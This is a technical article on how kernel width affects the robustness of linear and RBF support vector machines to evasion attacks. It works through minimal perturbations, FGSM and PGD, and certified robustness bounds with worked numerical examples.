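# Kernel width and the vulnerability of linear and RBF classifiers to evasion

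## Evasion, linear classifiers and kernel classifiers

An evasion attack changes an input to a trained classifier so that the classifier gives it the wrong label. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) gives the very simple example of misspelling "cheap" as "che4p" to get a message past a spam filter. The attacker does not tamper with the training data, which is a separate kind of attack called poisoning.

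Linear classifiers multiply each feature of the input by a fixed weight and add up the results, so a feature counts for just as much in an unusual input as in a typical one. A classifier built on a local kernel measures how close the input lies to stored training examples, and distant examples have almost no effect on the label. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributed the vulnerability of neural networks to their behaving too linearly, which is a reason to expect that fooling a classifier that relies only on nearby examples takes a larger change than fooling a linear one. Later measurements have given conflicting results, partly because people mean different things by "nearby" and "robust".

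### Measuring the change

A two-class classifier turns an input x, a list of d numbers called features, into a real number f(x) called the score. The sign of the score gives the label, and the inputs with f(x) = 0 form the decision boundary. The attacker adds a list of changes δ to x and succeeds if f(x + δ) has the wrong sign.

The size of δ depends on the norm used to measure it. The ℓ2 norm, ‖δ‖₂, is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest change to any single feature. The two can differ a great deal, so a robustness figure means little without its norm. For example, an image from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. If an attacker shifts every pixel by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the change measures 0.1 in ℓ∞ and 2.8 in ℓ2.

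Both norms are proxies for how hard a change is for a real attacker to make. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) point out that a spammer can alter only so many words before the message stops making sense, and that someone hiding malware in a PDF file can add content but cannot feasibly remove it.

The minimal perturbation for an input is the smallest change, in a stated norm, that flips the classifier's label. Its size is the distance from the input to the decision boundary. The budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make. An attacker whose budget exceeds the minimal perturbation will usually want to move the input well past the boundary because, as Biggio and colleagues observe, the defender could undo a bare crossing by moving the decision threshold slightly. Their attacker therefore pushes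 the score as far to the wrong side as the budget permits.

Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered test inputs. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that no change within the budget ε can turn into an error. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) counts inputs that the classifier already gets wrong as errors, so robust accuracy at ε = 0 equals clean accuracy. At any larger budget, it is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly and whose minimal perturbation exceeds ε.

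Experimenters cannot try every possible change to an input, so they run an attack and count the inputs that the classifier still labels correctly. An input is wrongly counted as robust if the attack misses every change that would have caused an error. Measured robust accuracy can therefore overstate the true figure but not understate it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) concede in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that one can never be certain an attack has found the worst example.

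### The linear case, worked exactly

For a linear classifier there is no need to search. The score is

f(x) = w·x + b,

where w lists the weights and b is a constant called the bias. Adding δ to the input changes the score by w·δ, wherever the input happens to lie. To reach the boundary the attacker needs w·δ = −f(x), and wants the smallest δ that achieves it.

In ℓ2, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives |w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂, so δ must have length at least |f(x)|/‖w‖₂ to reach the boundary. The change δ = −f(x)w/‖w‖₂² has exactly that length, so the best attack moves towards the boundary at right angles to it. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) applies this formula repeatedly to attack nonlinear classifiers. At each step, it treats the classifier as linear around the current point and moves to the boundary of that approximation.

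In ℓ∞ the corresponding bound is Hölder's inequality, |w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖₁‖δ‖∞, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The minimal perturbation is then |f(x)|/‖w‖₁. The attacker reaches it by moving every feature by that same amount, up or down according to the sign of its weight. (Strictly, both changes land on the boundary, and a hair more flips the label.)

For a linear classifier with two features, w = (3, 4) and b = −5, the input x = (2, 1) has a score of 6 + 4 − 5 = 5.

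- In ℓ2, ‖w‖₂ = 5, so the minimal perturbation is 5/5 = 1. The change is (−0.6, −0.8), which takes the input to (1.4, 0.2), where the score is 4.2 + 0.8 − 5 = 0.
- In ℓ∞, ‖w‖₁ = 7, so the minimal perturbation is 5/7 ≈ 0.71. Both features fall by 0.71, and the score again comes to 0.

Multiplying w and b by ten would raise the score to 50 without changing either distance. A large score alone is not evidence of safety, because the distances depend only on the ratio of the score to the size of the weights.

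The number of features matters too. If all d weights have magnitude m, then ‖w‖₂ = m√d while ‖w‖₁ = md. With 784 weights of magnitude 1 and a score of 5, the ℓ2 distance is about 0.18 and the ℓ∞ distance about 0.006, which is under two grey levels on the usual 255-step scale. This example exaggerates the vulnerability of linear classifiers a little, because scores tend to grow as features are added, but it shows how many tiny changes can add up.

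Random noise does far less damage than an adversarial change of the same length. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) prove in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* that a linear classifier's robustness to random noise exceeds its robustness to adversarial changes by a factor proportional to √d, which is 28 for MNIST. This is because a random direction in many dimensions is almost perpendicular to w, so most of the noise moves the input parallel to the boundary.

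### Support vector machines

The distance formula holds for any w and b. When a flat boundary can separate the two classes of training points, a linear support vector machine (SVM) chooses the separating boundary with the widest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point. It therefore makes the smallest ℓ2 minimal perturbation in the training set as large as possible. *Support-Vector Networks* (Cortes and Vapnik, 1995) extended the SVM to data that no boundary separates perfectly.

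Real classes usually overlap. The soft-margin SVM lets some training points fall inside the margin or on the wrong side, at a price. With labels yᵢ equal to +1 or −1, training minimises

½‖w‖₂² + C Σ ξᵢ,

where ξᵢ is the amount by which yᵢf(xᵢ) falls short of 1. A small ‖w‖₂ means a wide margin. The penalty C sets the exchange rate: a large C buys fewer violations with a narrower margin, and a small C does the reverse.

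In the solution, the weight vector is a sum over training points, w = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, with each αᵢ between 0 and C. Points safely beyond the margin have αᵢ = 0, so only the remaining points, called support vectors, determine the boundary. Substituting this sum into the linear score gives f(x) = Σ αᵢyᵢ(xᵢ·x) + b, in which the training data appear only through dot products with the input.

A kernel classifier replaces the dot product with another measure of similarity, the kernel k:

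f(x) = Σ αᵢyᵢk(x, xᵢ) + b.

Each support vector now moves the score toward its own class by its weight αᵢ, which is set in training, times its similarity to the input. For suitable functions k, this is the same as mapping the data into a larger feature space and fitting a linear SVM there, but without computing the map. This avoids considerable computation. Cortes and Vapnik note that a polynomial of degree 4 or 5 in 200 features may require a boundary in a billion-dimensional space.

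With a kernel, the SVM's wide margin is in the feature space, but the attacker works in the input space. No formula as simple as |f(x)|/‖w‖₂ gives the distance from an input to a curved boundary. Other training methods produce scores of the same general form. Yadav and colleagues test two of these, kernel ridge regression (which minimises squared error) and kernel logistic regression, alongside the SVM.

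### Gaussian and Laplacian kernels

The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel, also known as the radial basis function or RBF kernel:

k(x, z) = exp(−γ‖x − z‖₂²).

The RBF kernel equals 1 when the two points x and z coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The kernel width, σ, sets the distance over which it falls. Here σ is defined as 1/√(2γ), so the kernel is exp(−‖x − z‖₂²/2σ²) and a large γ means a narrow kernel.

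Papers define kernel width differently. Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, write the kernel with the same γ but call √(2/γ) its width, which is twice σ. Biggio and colleagues, in a density estimate that forms part of their attack, divide the squared distance by a bandwidth h, which equals 2σ² and is therefore a squared distance. For γ = 100, the same kernel has σ ≈ 0.071, a Han and Rubinstein width of 0.141 and h = 0.01. Yadav and colleagues use σ for the Gaussian as here, but in their general formula γ is an exponent applied to the distance.

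Even with the convention settled, the effect of a given γ depends on the scale and number of the features. Points whose features are scaled from −1 to 1 lie twice as far apart as the same points scaled from 0 to 1, and need a γ four times smaller to give the same classifier. The number of features matters even more. At γ = 100, two points that differ by 0.1 in each of two features have a similarity of 0.14. If they differ by 0.1 in each of 784 features, the similarity is about 10⁻³⁴⁰, which standard double-precision arithmetic rounds to zero.

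The Laplacian kernel, exp(−‖x − z‖/σ), uses the plain distance instead of its square. Yadav and colleagues measure that distance in ℓ2, while Biggio and colleagues use ℓ1, the sum of absolute differences. The Laplacian has a sharp peak where the Gaussian is rounded, and a longer tail:

| Distance between points | Gaussian kernel | Laplacian kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| σ | 0.61 | 0.37 |
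| 2σ | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 3σ | 0.011 | 0.050 |
| 5σ | 0.000004 | 0.007 |

At a distance of 5σ, the Laplacian similarity is about 1,800 times the Gaussian similarity, so two classifiers with the same σ but different kernels differ in how local they are.

### Local is not the same as nonlinear

A kernel is local when it is so narrow, relative to the spacing of the data, that only nearby training points affect the score. Locality is a stronger property than nonlinearity, though discussions of evasion often treat them as the same. The polynomial kernel (x·z + c)^p is nonlinear for any p above 1, but its value can grow as the input moves away from a training point. With one feature, p = 2, c = 1 and a training point at 1, the similarity is 4 for an input at 1 and 121 for an input at 10. With a Gaussian kernel and σ = 1, the similarity for the input at 10 is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸.

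A Gaussian kernel is no longer local when σ is much larger than the spread of the data, because every training point then influences every label. Nonlinearity alone does not generally protect a classifier either. Fawzi and colleagues prove upper bounds on robustness for both linear and quadratic classifiers, and where the classes differ only slightly, no classifier from either family is robust, even if its accuracy is good. Any advantage specific to kernels that rely on nearby examples must come from locality, which depends on the width.

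### FGSM and PGD

When the decision boundary is curved, the attacker has to search for it, usually by using the gradient, which measures how fast the score or the training loss changes with each feature. Biggio and colleagues used the gradient to attack neural networks and SVMs with nonlinear kernels. Earlier work on evasion had dealt only with linear classifiers and a limited class of others.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step. It computes the gradient of the loss L at the input and moves every feature by the whole budget, in whichever direction raises the loss:

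x + ε·sign(∇L).

FGSM is exactly the best ℓ∞ attack on a linear classifier with logistic loss, because the gradient is a multiple of w everywhere. On a nonlinear classifier, it only estimates the best attack from the gradient at the starting point. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that FGSM needed an average change five times larger than their own attack did to fool a small convolutional network on MNIST. Part of that gap arises because they measured the changes in ℓ2, although FGSM is an ℓ∞ attack, and gave FGSM a single ε for the whole test set. Still, *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) reports that later work confirmed that FGSM underestimates worst-case vulnerability.

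Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and moving the input back to the nearest permitted point if it exceeds the budget. Attackers often restart it from several random points within the budget because a single run may fail. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts on each of a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence came from neural networks and may not carry over to classifiers with a narrow Gaussian kernel, whose scores can be almost flat over large regions.

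PGD can evade some RBF classifiers, though. SecML's *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning models*, a tutorial for a Python library, trains Gaussian-kernel SVMs on 1,000 points with two features, drawn from three clusters. Cross-validation selects γ = 100, and clean accuracy is 99%. PGD then changes the predicted label of a test point with an ℓ2 change of at most 0.4, and the tutorial reports successful evasion with changes as small as 0.1. This is weaker evidence of vulnerability than it may seem, because the features are scaled to run from 0 to 1, so a change of 0.1 is roughly the standard deviation of one cluster, and the tutorial attacks no linear classifier for comparison.

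### What "more robust" can mean

In the strongest sense, one classifier is more robust than another if its minimal perturbations are larger. This holds against every attacker with a given budget, including those using methods not yet invented, but it is hard to establish for a curved boundary. Yadav and colleagues estimate the distance for individual inputs by running an attack at different budgets and searching for the smallest one that works, which gives an upper bound on the true distance.

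A weaker claim is that one particular attack fails. Han and Rubinstein report that narrower kernels made SVMs more robust to gradient descent, counting an attack as successful only if it flips the label within 30 steps. Even if this result is sound, a small change that flips the label could still exist. Gradients can vanish or point in the wrong direction even when the decision boundary is close, which is known as gradient masking.

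People also call a classifier robust when it has low confidence in its mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues describe RBF networks, whose units respond to distance from a learned centre, as naturally immune to adversarial examples, but only in the sense that they have "low confidence when they are fooled". The label is still wrong, but the low confidence helps if the system can withhold labels below some confidence threshold and if correct labels come with noticeably higher confidence.

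One of these properties can change greatly without affecting another, even in the two-feature linear example. Replacing its score f(x) with tanh(1000·f(x)), which levels off at −1 and 1, leaves every label the same but makes the gradient at (2, 1) zero to machine precision, so a gradient attack on the score never leaves that point. If the original score is instead divided by 1,000 and converted to a probability with the logistic function, confidence at (2, 1) drops from over 99% to 50.1%, and confidence in any nearby mistake is similarly low. In both versions, an ℓ2 change of slightly more than 1 still flips the label.

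## How kernel width changes the distance to the decision boundary

The linear distance formula, |f(x)|/‖w‖₂, does not carry over to a Gaussian-kernel classifier at ordinary widths, but the boundary becomes simple when the kernel is very wide or very narrow. *Asymptotic Behaviors of Support Vector Machines with Gaussian Kernel* (Keerthi and Lin, 2003) derives both limits for the SVM. Keerthi and Lin wanted a quick way to choose σ and C for accuracy and did not consider attacks, but the distances can be derived from their formulas for the boundary. Distances here are true minimal perturbations, whether or not any attack would find them, and are measured in ℓ2 unless another norm is named.

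### A very wide kernel gives a linear SVM

When σ is much larger than the distances between points, the exponent in the kernel is close to 0. Since exp(−t) ≈ 1 − t for small t,

k(x, xᵢ) ≈ 1 − ‖x‖²/2σ² − ‖xᵢ‖²/2σ² + (x·xᵢ)/σ².

The score adds up these similarities, each multiplied by αᵢyᵢ, and then adds b. SVM training requires Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0, which means that the two classes carry equal total weight. The terms 1 and ‖x‖²/2σ² are the same for every training point, so they cancel. The term ‖xᵢ‖²/2σ² does not depend on the input and only adds a constant. This leaves

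f(x) ≈ Σ (αᵢ/σ²)yᵢ(xᵢ·x) + constant,

which is a linear score with weight vector w = Σ (αᵢ/σ²)yᵢxᵢ.

The size of w depends on C, the upper limit on each αᵢ. If C stays fixed while σ grows, αᵢ/σ² shrinks to 0 and the score becomes nearly constant. Keerthi and Lin show that the classifier then assigns every input of interest to the larger class. If instead C = C̃σ² for a constant C̃, αᵢ/σ² can lie anywhere from 0 to C̃, the same range as in a linear SVM with penalty C̃. They prove that the score at any point converges to that linear SVM's score, provided the linear SVM has a unique bias. The next term in the expansion of the kernel, ‖x − xᵢ‖⁴/8σ⁴, vanishes even when multiplied by weights that grow as σ². The minimal perturbation therefore converges to |f(x)|/‖w‖₂.

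Linear SVMs are a limiting case of RBF SVMs. Keerthi and Lin conclude that a thorough search over C and σ for accuracy makes it unnecessary to try a linear SVM. Much the same holds for robustness, because some RBF SVM can match a given linear SVM's minimal perturbations as closely as desired. This doesn't establish whether a narrower kernel would do better.

The result also makes experiments that vary γ and hold C fixed harder to interpret. For wide kernels, the classifier depends on C and σ almost entirely through the ratio C/σ², which equals 2γC. With C = 1, raising γ from 0.001 to 0.1 raises the penalty of the equivalent linear SVM from 0.002 to 0.2. This increase can change the margin considerably even if the boundary stays almost flat.

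### A very narrow kernel isolates each training point

As σ shrinks with C fixed, the similarity between any two different training points tends to 0, while each point's similarity to itself remains 1. The kernel matrix, which lists the similarities between all pairs of training points, therefore tends to the identity matrix. In this limit, each training point affects the score only near itself, and f(xᵢ) = αᵢyᵢ + b.

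Suppose that n₊ of the n training points are positive and n₋ are negative, with n₊ > n₋. If C is large enough, every training point lies exactly on the margin, with a score of 1 or −1. All points in a class have the same weight, so there are three unknowns and three equations:

- α₊ + b = 1 for the positive points
- α₋ − b = 1 for the negative points
- n₊α₊ = n₋α₋, because the classes carry equal total weight

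The solution, which agrees with Keerthi and Lin's, is b = (n₊ − n₋)/n, α₊ = 2n₋/n and α₋ = 2n₊/n. With 600 positive and 400 negative points, the bias is 0.2, and the weights are 0.8 for each positive point and 1.2 for each negative point.

Away from the training data, the kernel terms vanish and the score is just b, which is positive. It drops below zero only near a negative training point. At a distance r from such a point the score is b − α₋exp(−γr²), which changes sign at

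r = √(ln(2n₊/(n₊ − n₋))/γ).

Keerthi and Lin describe small regions around the minority examples but don't state their radius, which can be calculated from the weights and bias they give. With 600 majority and 400 minority points, the radius is √(ln 6/γ), or about 1.34/√γ, which is 0.134 at γ = 100 and 0.0134 at γ = 10,000.

The radius also depends on how evenly the classes split the data. For 1,000 training points:

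| Positive / negative points | Bias b | Weight of a negative point | Radius around a negative point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 990 / 10 | 0.98 | 1.98 | 0.84/√γ |
| 900 / 100 | 0.80 | 1.80 | 0.90/√γ |
| 600 / 400 | 0.20 | 1.20 | 1.34/√γ |
| 510 / 490 | 0.02 | 1.02 | 1.98/√γ |

This assumes that C is at least 2n₊/n, which is 1.2 in the 600/400 case and never more than 2 for any split. Below half that threshold (0.6 here), the classifier labels everything positive, including the negative training points. Between 0.6 and 1.2, the negative regions are smaller. At C = 0.9, for example, their radius is 0.90/√γ.

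### Default and enclosed classes

At any width, the score of a Gaussian-kernel SVM approaches its bias term b far from the support vectors, so the sign of b determines the label there. Mendes Júnior, Boult and colleagues (2016) prove in *Specialized Support Vector Machines for Open-set Recognition* that the region labelled positive is bounded if and only if b is negative. When b is not zero, one class (the default class) covers all of the space far from the data, and the other (the enclosed class) occupies only bounded regions around its own training points. A linear classifier has no default or enclosed class, because each of its classes extends to infinity on one side of the boundary.

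Mendes Júnior and colleagues were working on a different problem, identifying which of several suspect cameras took a photograph. A classifier for this task must be able to return "none of them", but if a class extends to infinity, the classifier will assign it photographs that resemble nothing in its training data. To prevent this, they modified SVM training to force the bias to be negative. Their theorem holds for any kernel that depends only on distance and falls to zero as the distance grows.

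Which class is enclosed matters a great deal to an attacker. A spammer only wants to get spam labeled as legitimate. This requires just leaving the region around known spam if spam is the enclosed class, but getting close to a known legitimate message if legitimate mail is enclosed, which is presumably much harder. In the narrow limit, the class with fewer training examples is enclosed, so the spammer's task depends on how many messages of each kind the defender collected. At moderate widths, b can have either sign, depending on the data.

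### Balanced classes and nearest neighbours

With n₊ = n₋ the bias in the narrow limit is 0 and there is no default class. Keerthi and Lin exclude this case from their analysis. It can be worked out for two training points on a line, a positive one at 1 with weight α₁ and a negative one at −1 with weight α₂, if b is fixed at 0. The score is

f(x) = α₁exp(−γ(x − 1)²) − α₂exp(−γ(x + 1)²).

Setting it to zero and taking logarithms gives ln(α₁/α₂) = γ(x − 1)² − γ(x + 1)² = −4γx, so the boundary is at x = −ln(α₁/α₂)/(4γ). If the positive point has three times the weight of the negative one:

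| γ | Position of the boundary | Distance from the positive point | Distance from the negative point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.75 | 3.75 | on the wrong side |
| 1 | −0.27 | 1.27 | 0.73 |
| 10 | −0.03 | 1.03 | 0.97 |

At γ = 0.1, the classifier mislabels the negative point because the positive point has more weight. As the kernel narrows, the weights matter less and the boundary approaches the midpoint. Once the boundary lies between the points, any further shift increases its distance from the negative point and decreases its distance from the positive point by the same amount. With more features, the boundary between two such points is still flat at every kernel width, even though the kernel is nonlinear, because the squared distances to the two points differ by a linear function of x.

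The same thing happens with many training points. Each contributes ± its weight times its similarity to the input, exp(−γd²), where d is its distance from the input. If the nearest training point is at distance 1 and the next is at 1.1, the nearest point's similarity is 1.2 times the other's at γ = 1 and over a billion times the other's at γ = 100. As γ grows, the classifier comes to assign the label of the nearest training point, which is the nearest-neighbour rule.

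Under the nearest-neighbour rule, the distance to the boundary no longer depends on γ, so narrowing the kernel further does not reduce it. Let d₁ be the distance from an input to the nearest training point of its own class and d₂ the distance to the nearest one of the other class, with d₁ < d₂. Moving the input by a distance δ can increase d₁ by at most δ and reduce d₂ by at most δ, so the smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary is at least (d₂ − d₁)/2. This lower bound is substantial if the classes are far apart.

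*When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (2020) gives this some support. It reports that when the classes are well separated, nearest neighbours are robust in the large-sample limit, but histogram classifiers, which divide the space into cells and label each cell, are not. For overlapping classes, it recommends first removing training points that lie too close to the other class. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) adds that rules with too few neighbours can converge to the best possible accuracy and still fall short on robustness. An input is robust only if every point within the attacker's budget also has the right label, so a single stray training example can make all the inputs around it non-robust.

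The nearest-neighbour limit requires b to be zero. If the same two points have weights of 3 and 1 but b is 0.01, then at γ = 10 the kernel terms are tiny near the midpoint and the bias determines the label. The boundary now encloses the negative point at a distance of 0.68 instead of 0.97. At γ = 100 the distance is 0.21. An SVM trained without a bias term avoids this, but in a standard SVM even a very small bias will outweigh the kernel terms at any fixed distance from the data once γ is large enough.

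### Getting in and getting out

The effect of the bias is easiest to see with a single training point c and the score

f(x) = exp(−γ‖x − c‖²) − 0.5.

The positive region is a ball around c with radius √(ln 2/γ), which is 0.83 at γ = 1, 0.26 at γ = 10 and 0.08 at γ = 100. An input at c must move by the radius to leave the ball and be classified as negative, the default class. An input at distance 2 from c must move 1.17, 1.74 or 1.92 at those values of γ to enter the ball. Narrowing the kernel therefore makes evasion harder for negative inputs but easier for positive ones.

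As the kernel width approaches zero with a nonzero bias, an attacker must move a default-class input almost all the way to the nearest enclosed-class training point to change its label, but needs to move an enclosed-class input only slightly. The nearest-neighbour rule would instead put the boundary halfway between two training points of opposite classes. If attackers can target either class, as robust accuracy usually assumes, the enclosed class is the more vulnerable one.

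Random noise can also move inputs out of the enclosed class. The boundary of the ball is equally far from c in every direction, so noise slightly longer than the radius takes an input at c out of the ball, just as the best attack would. With a linear classifier, random noise typically has to be about √d times longer than the best attack to cross the boundary. But random noise is very unlikely to move an input into a distant ball, because in many dimensions a random step usually takes the input slightly further from c.

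The change needed to leave the ball is even smaller when measured in the ℓ∞ norm, because the attacker can spread it over all d features. Starting from c, changing each feature by r/√d is enough. For a 784-pixel image and γ = 1, that is 0.030 per pixel, or under eight grey levels out of 255. A linear classifier is also vulnerable to many tiny changes, and making the kernel local does not remove this weakness for the enclosed class.

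This is consistent with Han and Rubinstein's finding that their SVMs resisted gradient-descent attacks better at large γ, because an attack can fail more often even as the boundary moves closer.

### Between the limits

In practice, people rarely choose a width near the narrow limit. Keerthi and Lin used cross-validation to pick C and σ on ten datasets. Their grid covered values of log σ² from −10 to 10, and the selected values all lay between 0 and 7. At moderate widths, the regions around neighbouring points of the same class merge, so an input's distance to the boundary depends on the shape of the merged region.

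With the threshold of 0.5 used above, the regions around two points with weight 1 join up when the points are less than about 2.35/√γ apart. Imagine five such points in a row on a plane, spaced 1 apart, with no other training points nearby. An input at the middle point can leave the positive region along the row or at right angles to it:

| γ | Distance out along the row | Distance out sideways |
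|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.48 | 4.60 |
| 1 | 2.87 | 1.12 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

At γ = 10, the five points are isolated and the middle one is no safer than if it were alone. At γ = 1, the regions have merged and leaving along the row takes more than ten times as far, but an attacker would go sideways. The neighbours help much less in that direction, where the thickness of the region still depends mainly on the kernel width. (An actual SVM would readjust its weights for each γ, so the figures would differ, though the sideways weakness would probably remain.)

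This could matter a lot for images because handwritten digits vary in far fewer ways than 784 independent pixels allow, so most directions in pixel space lead away from the data. If the bias favours the other class, an attacker may be able to flip the label by moving the image away from everything in the training set, without making it look like another digit. A wider kernel makes this harder, up to the point where it is too wide to distinguish the two classes well.

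### A guaranteed distance from the RKHS norm

For a classifier with thousands of support vectors, nobody can solve for the boundary by hand. It is possible, however, to derive a distance within which the label cannot change, using the size of the score function. Write g = f − b for the kernel part of the score. Its RKHS norm ‖g‖, which measures the size of g in the function space that the kernel defines, comes directly from the trained weights:

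‖g‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼyᵢyⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The kernel maps each input x to a point φ(x) in a feature space, where g acts as a linear function, g(x) = ⟨g, φ(x)⟩. Moving the input by δ moves φ(x) by a distance whose square is

k(x, x) + k(x + δ, x + δ) − 2k(x, x + δ) = 2 − 2exp(−γ‖δ‖²).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the score changes by at most ‖g‖ times the distance moved in feature space. To flip the label, it has to change by at least |f(x)|. So any change that flips the label satisfies f(x)² ≤ ‖g‖²(2 − 2exp(−γ‖δ‖²)), which rearranges to

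‖δ‖² ≥ −(1/γ) ln(1 − f(x)²/(2‖g‖²)).

If |f(x)| exceeds √2‖g‖, the logarithm is undefined and no change can flip the label. With f(x) = 1 and ‖g‖ = 5, the guaranteed distance is 0.142 at γ = 1 and 0.014 at γ = 100.

When |f(x)|/‖g‖ is small, the guarantee is close to σ|f(x)|/‖g‖. The ratio |f(x)|/‖g‖ is the distance to the flat boundary in feature space, as for any linear classifier, and multiplying by σ converts it into a distance in input space.

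Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, use the same conversion to train kernel regression models. They let the adversary move φ(x) by up to a radius ρ in feature space, because the worst squared error then has the exact form (|y − f(x)| + ρ‖f‖)². An adversary restricted to the matching radius in input space cannot cause a larger error. For the Gaussian kernel they give the input radius as √(ln(2/(2 − ρ))/γ), but the formula should contain ρ² instead of ρ, because their appendix treats the squared feature-space distance as the distance. For ρ = 0.2 and γ = 1, the printed formula gives 0.32 and the corrected one gives 0.14.

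Penalising the norm heavily also limits what the model can fit. On a dataset of abalone measurements, Ribeiro and colleagues' model explained 56% of the variance in unaltered test data when trained with ρ = 0.01, and 38% with ρ = 0.1.

Both f(x) and ‖g‖ depend on γ, so the factor 1/γ alone does not show that narrow kernels are less robust. In the wide limit, for example, σ grows without bound, but by Keerthi and Lin's scaling ‖g‖ grows in proportion to σ and approaches σ‖w‖₂. The two factors of σ in the guarantee cancel, leaving |f(x)|/‖w‖₂, which is exactly the linear distance.

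The guaranteed distance can also shrink while the true distance grows. In the single-point example, ‖g‖ = 1 at every width. For the input 2 away from c, raising γ from 1 to 100 reduces the guaranteed distance from 0.35 to 0.04 but increases the true distance from 1.17 to 1.92. The bound is calculated for the steepest possible change in score, starting at the input, but the score is nearly flat until the input comes close to c.

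The bound is even looser with many training points. With 600 positive and 400 negative points, ‖g‖² tends to 4n₊n₋/n = 960 as the kernel narrows. A negative training point has a score of −1, so the bound guarantees a distance of only 0.023/√γ, while the true distance is 1.34/√γ, nearly 60 times as large. The bound is this loose because all 1,000 training points add to the norm, although the other 999 have almost no effect on the score near this one.

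### Bounds from local slopes

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, avoid this problem by considering only the slopes near the input. For a two-class score, let G(R) be the steepest slope of f anywhere within a distance R of x. An attacker who stays within that distance has to travel at least |f(x)|/G(R) to bring the score to zero. The label therefore cannot change within a distance of

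min(R, |f(x)|/G(R)),

and the defender can choose whichever R makes this largest. Their theorem covers any number of classes, using differences between class scores, and any ℓp norm. For a linear classifier the slope is the same everywhere, and the bound equals the true distance.

Hein and Andriushchenko argue against a bound based on the steepest slope anywhere in the space, though it would be simpler to compute. They reason that an ideal robust classifier is nearly constant over large regions and changes sharply between them, so its steepest slope would be a very poor guide to its behavior near most inputs. In their tests on neural networks with one hidden layer, local slopes gave guarantees up to eight times as large as those from the global slope.

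The difference is especially large for narrow kernels. Applied to the single-point example, with the local slopes calculated exactly, their theorem gives the following:

| Input | γ | True distance | Guarantee from local slopes | Guarantee from the RKHS norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At c | 1 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| At c | 10 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| At c | 100 | 0.083 | 0.060 | 0.037 |
| 2 away from c | 1 | 1.17 | 0.82 | 0.35 |
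| 2 away from c | 10 | 1.74 | 1.41 | 0.12 |
| 2 away from c | 100 | 1.92 | 1.77 | 0.037 |

At c, both guarantees shrink along with the true distance. For the input 2 away, the guarantee from local slopes correctly rises as the kernel narrows, because the flat region around the input grows. The guarantee from the steepest slope anywhere would be only 0.058 for that input at γ = 100.

For a real kernel classifier, G(R) is hard to calculate exactly. The squared slope is a sum over all pairs of training points, and Hein and Andriushchenko bound each pair's contribution separately over the ball of radius R. They call the result "not very tight", since different pairs reach their extremes at different places in the ball. Their method is loose even with a single training point, giving 0.50/√γ at c where the exact slopes give 0.60/√γ. Guarantees need not fall as γ rises, even though the formula for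 the slope has a factor of 2γ in front, because the exponential terms after it shrink rapidly for training points that are not close to the input.

The sum over pairs also takes a lot of computation, since MNIST's 60,000 training images form 3.6 billion ordered pairs. The paper reports kernel guarantees only for the settings with the best test performance. These guarantees were weaker than those for its neural networks, which the paper attributes mainly to the looseness of the bound, so they don't show that the kernel classifiers had closer decision boundaries.

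The experiments also left out very narrow kernels. They used values of γ between 0.5/ρ² and 4/ρ², where ρ is the average distance from a training image to its 40 nearest neighbours. The kernel width σ therefore ranged from ρ down to about 0.35ρ. Two images a distance ρ apart have a similarity of 0.61 at the widest setting and 0.02 at the narrowest, so neighbouring images could still influence each other, especially with the wider kernels.

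Their experiments also show that the distance depends on the regulariser as well as the kernel width. Standard kernel training penalises the RKHS norm, which for kernels like the Gaussian means penalising derivatives of the score of every order. Hein and Andriushchenko argue that the higher-order derivatives are irrelevant to robustness, and instead penalise the differences between the slopes of the class scores at the training points. On MNIST, with γ chosen from the same four values, this lowered the test error and increased the size of the smallest label-flipping changes they could find. Those sizes are only upper bounds on the true distances, but some of the altered images looked like plausible borderline cases between two digits, which suggests that the boundary had moved to roughly where a person would put it.

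## Why gradient attacks stall on narrow kernels

A gradient attack bases each step on the slope of the classifier's score at the current input. With a narrow Gaussian kernel, that slope can be close to zero or point the wrong way even when the boundary is near.

### The slope of a Gaussian-kernel score

Biggio and colleagues give the gradient of the score as

∇f(x) = −2γ Σ αᵢyᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)(x − xᵢ).

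Each support vector contributes a term along the line that joins it to the input. At distance r the term has length 2γαᵢr·exp(−γr²). The factor r makes it zero when the input sits exactly on the support vector, and the exponential makes it negligible a few kernel widths away. It is largest at r = σ:

| Distance from the support vector | Slope, relative to its maximum |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.1σ | 0.16 |
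| σ | 1 |
| 3σ | 0.055 |
| 5σ | 0.00003 |
| 10σ | 3 × 10⁻²¹ |

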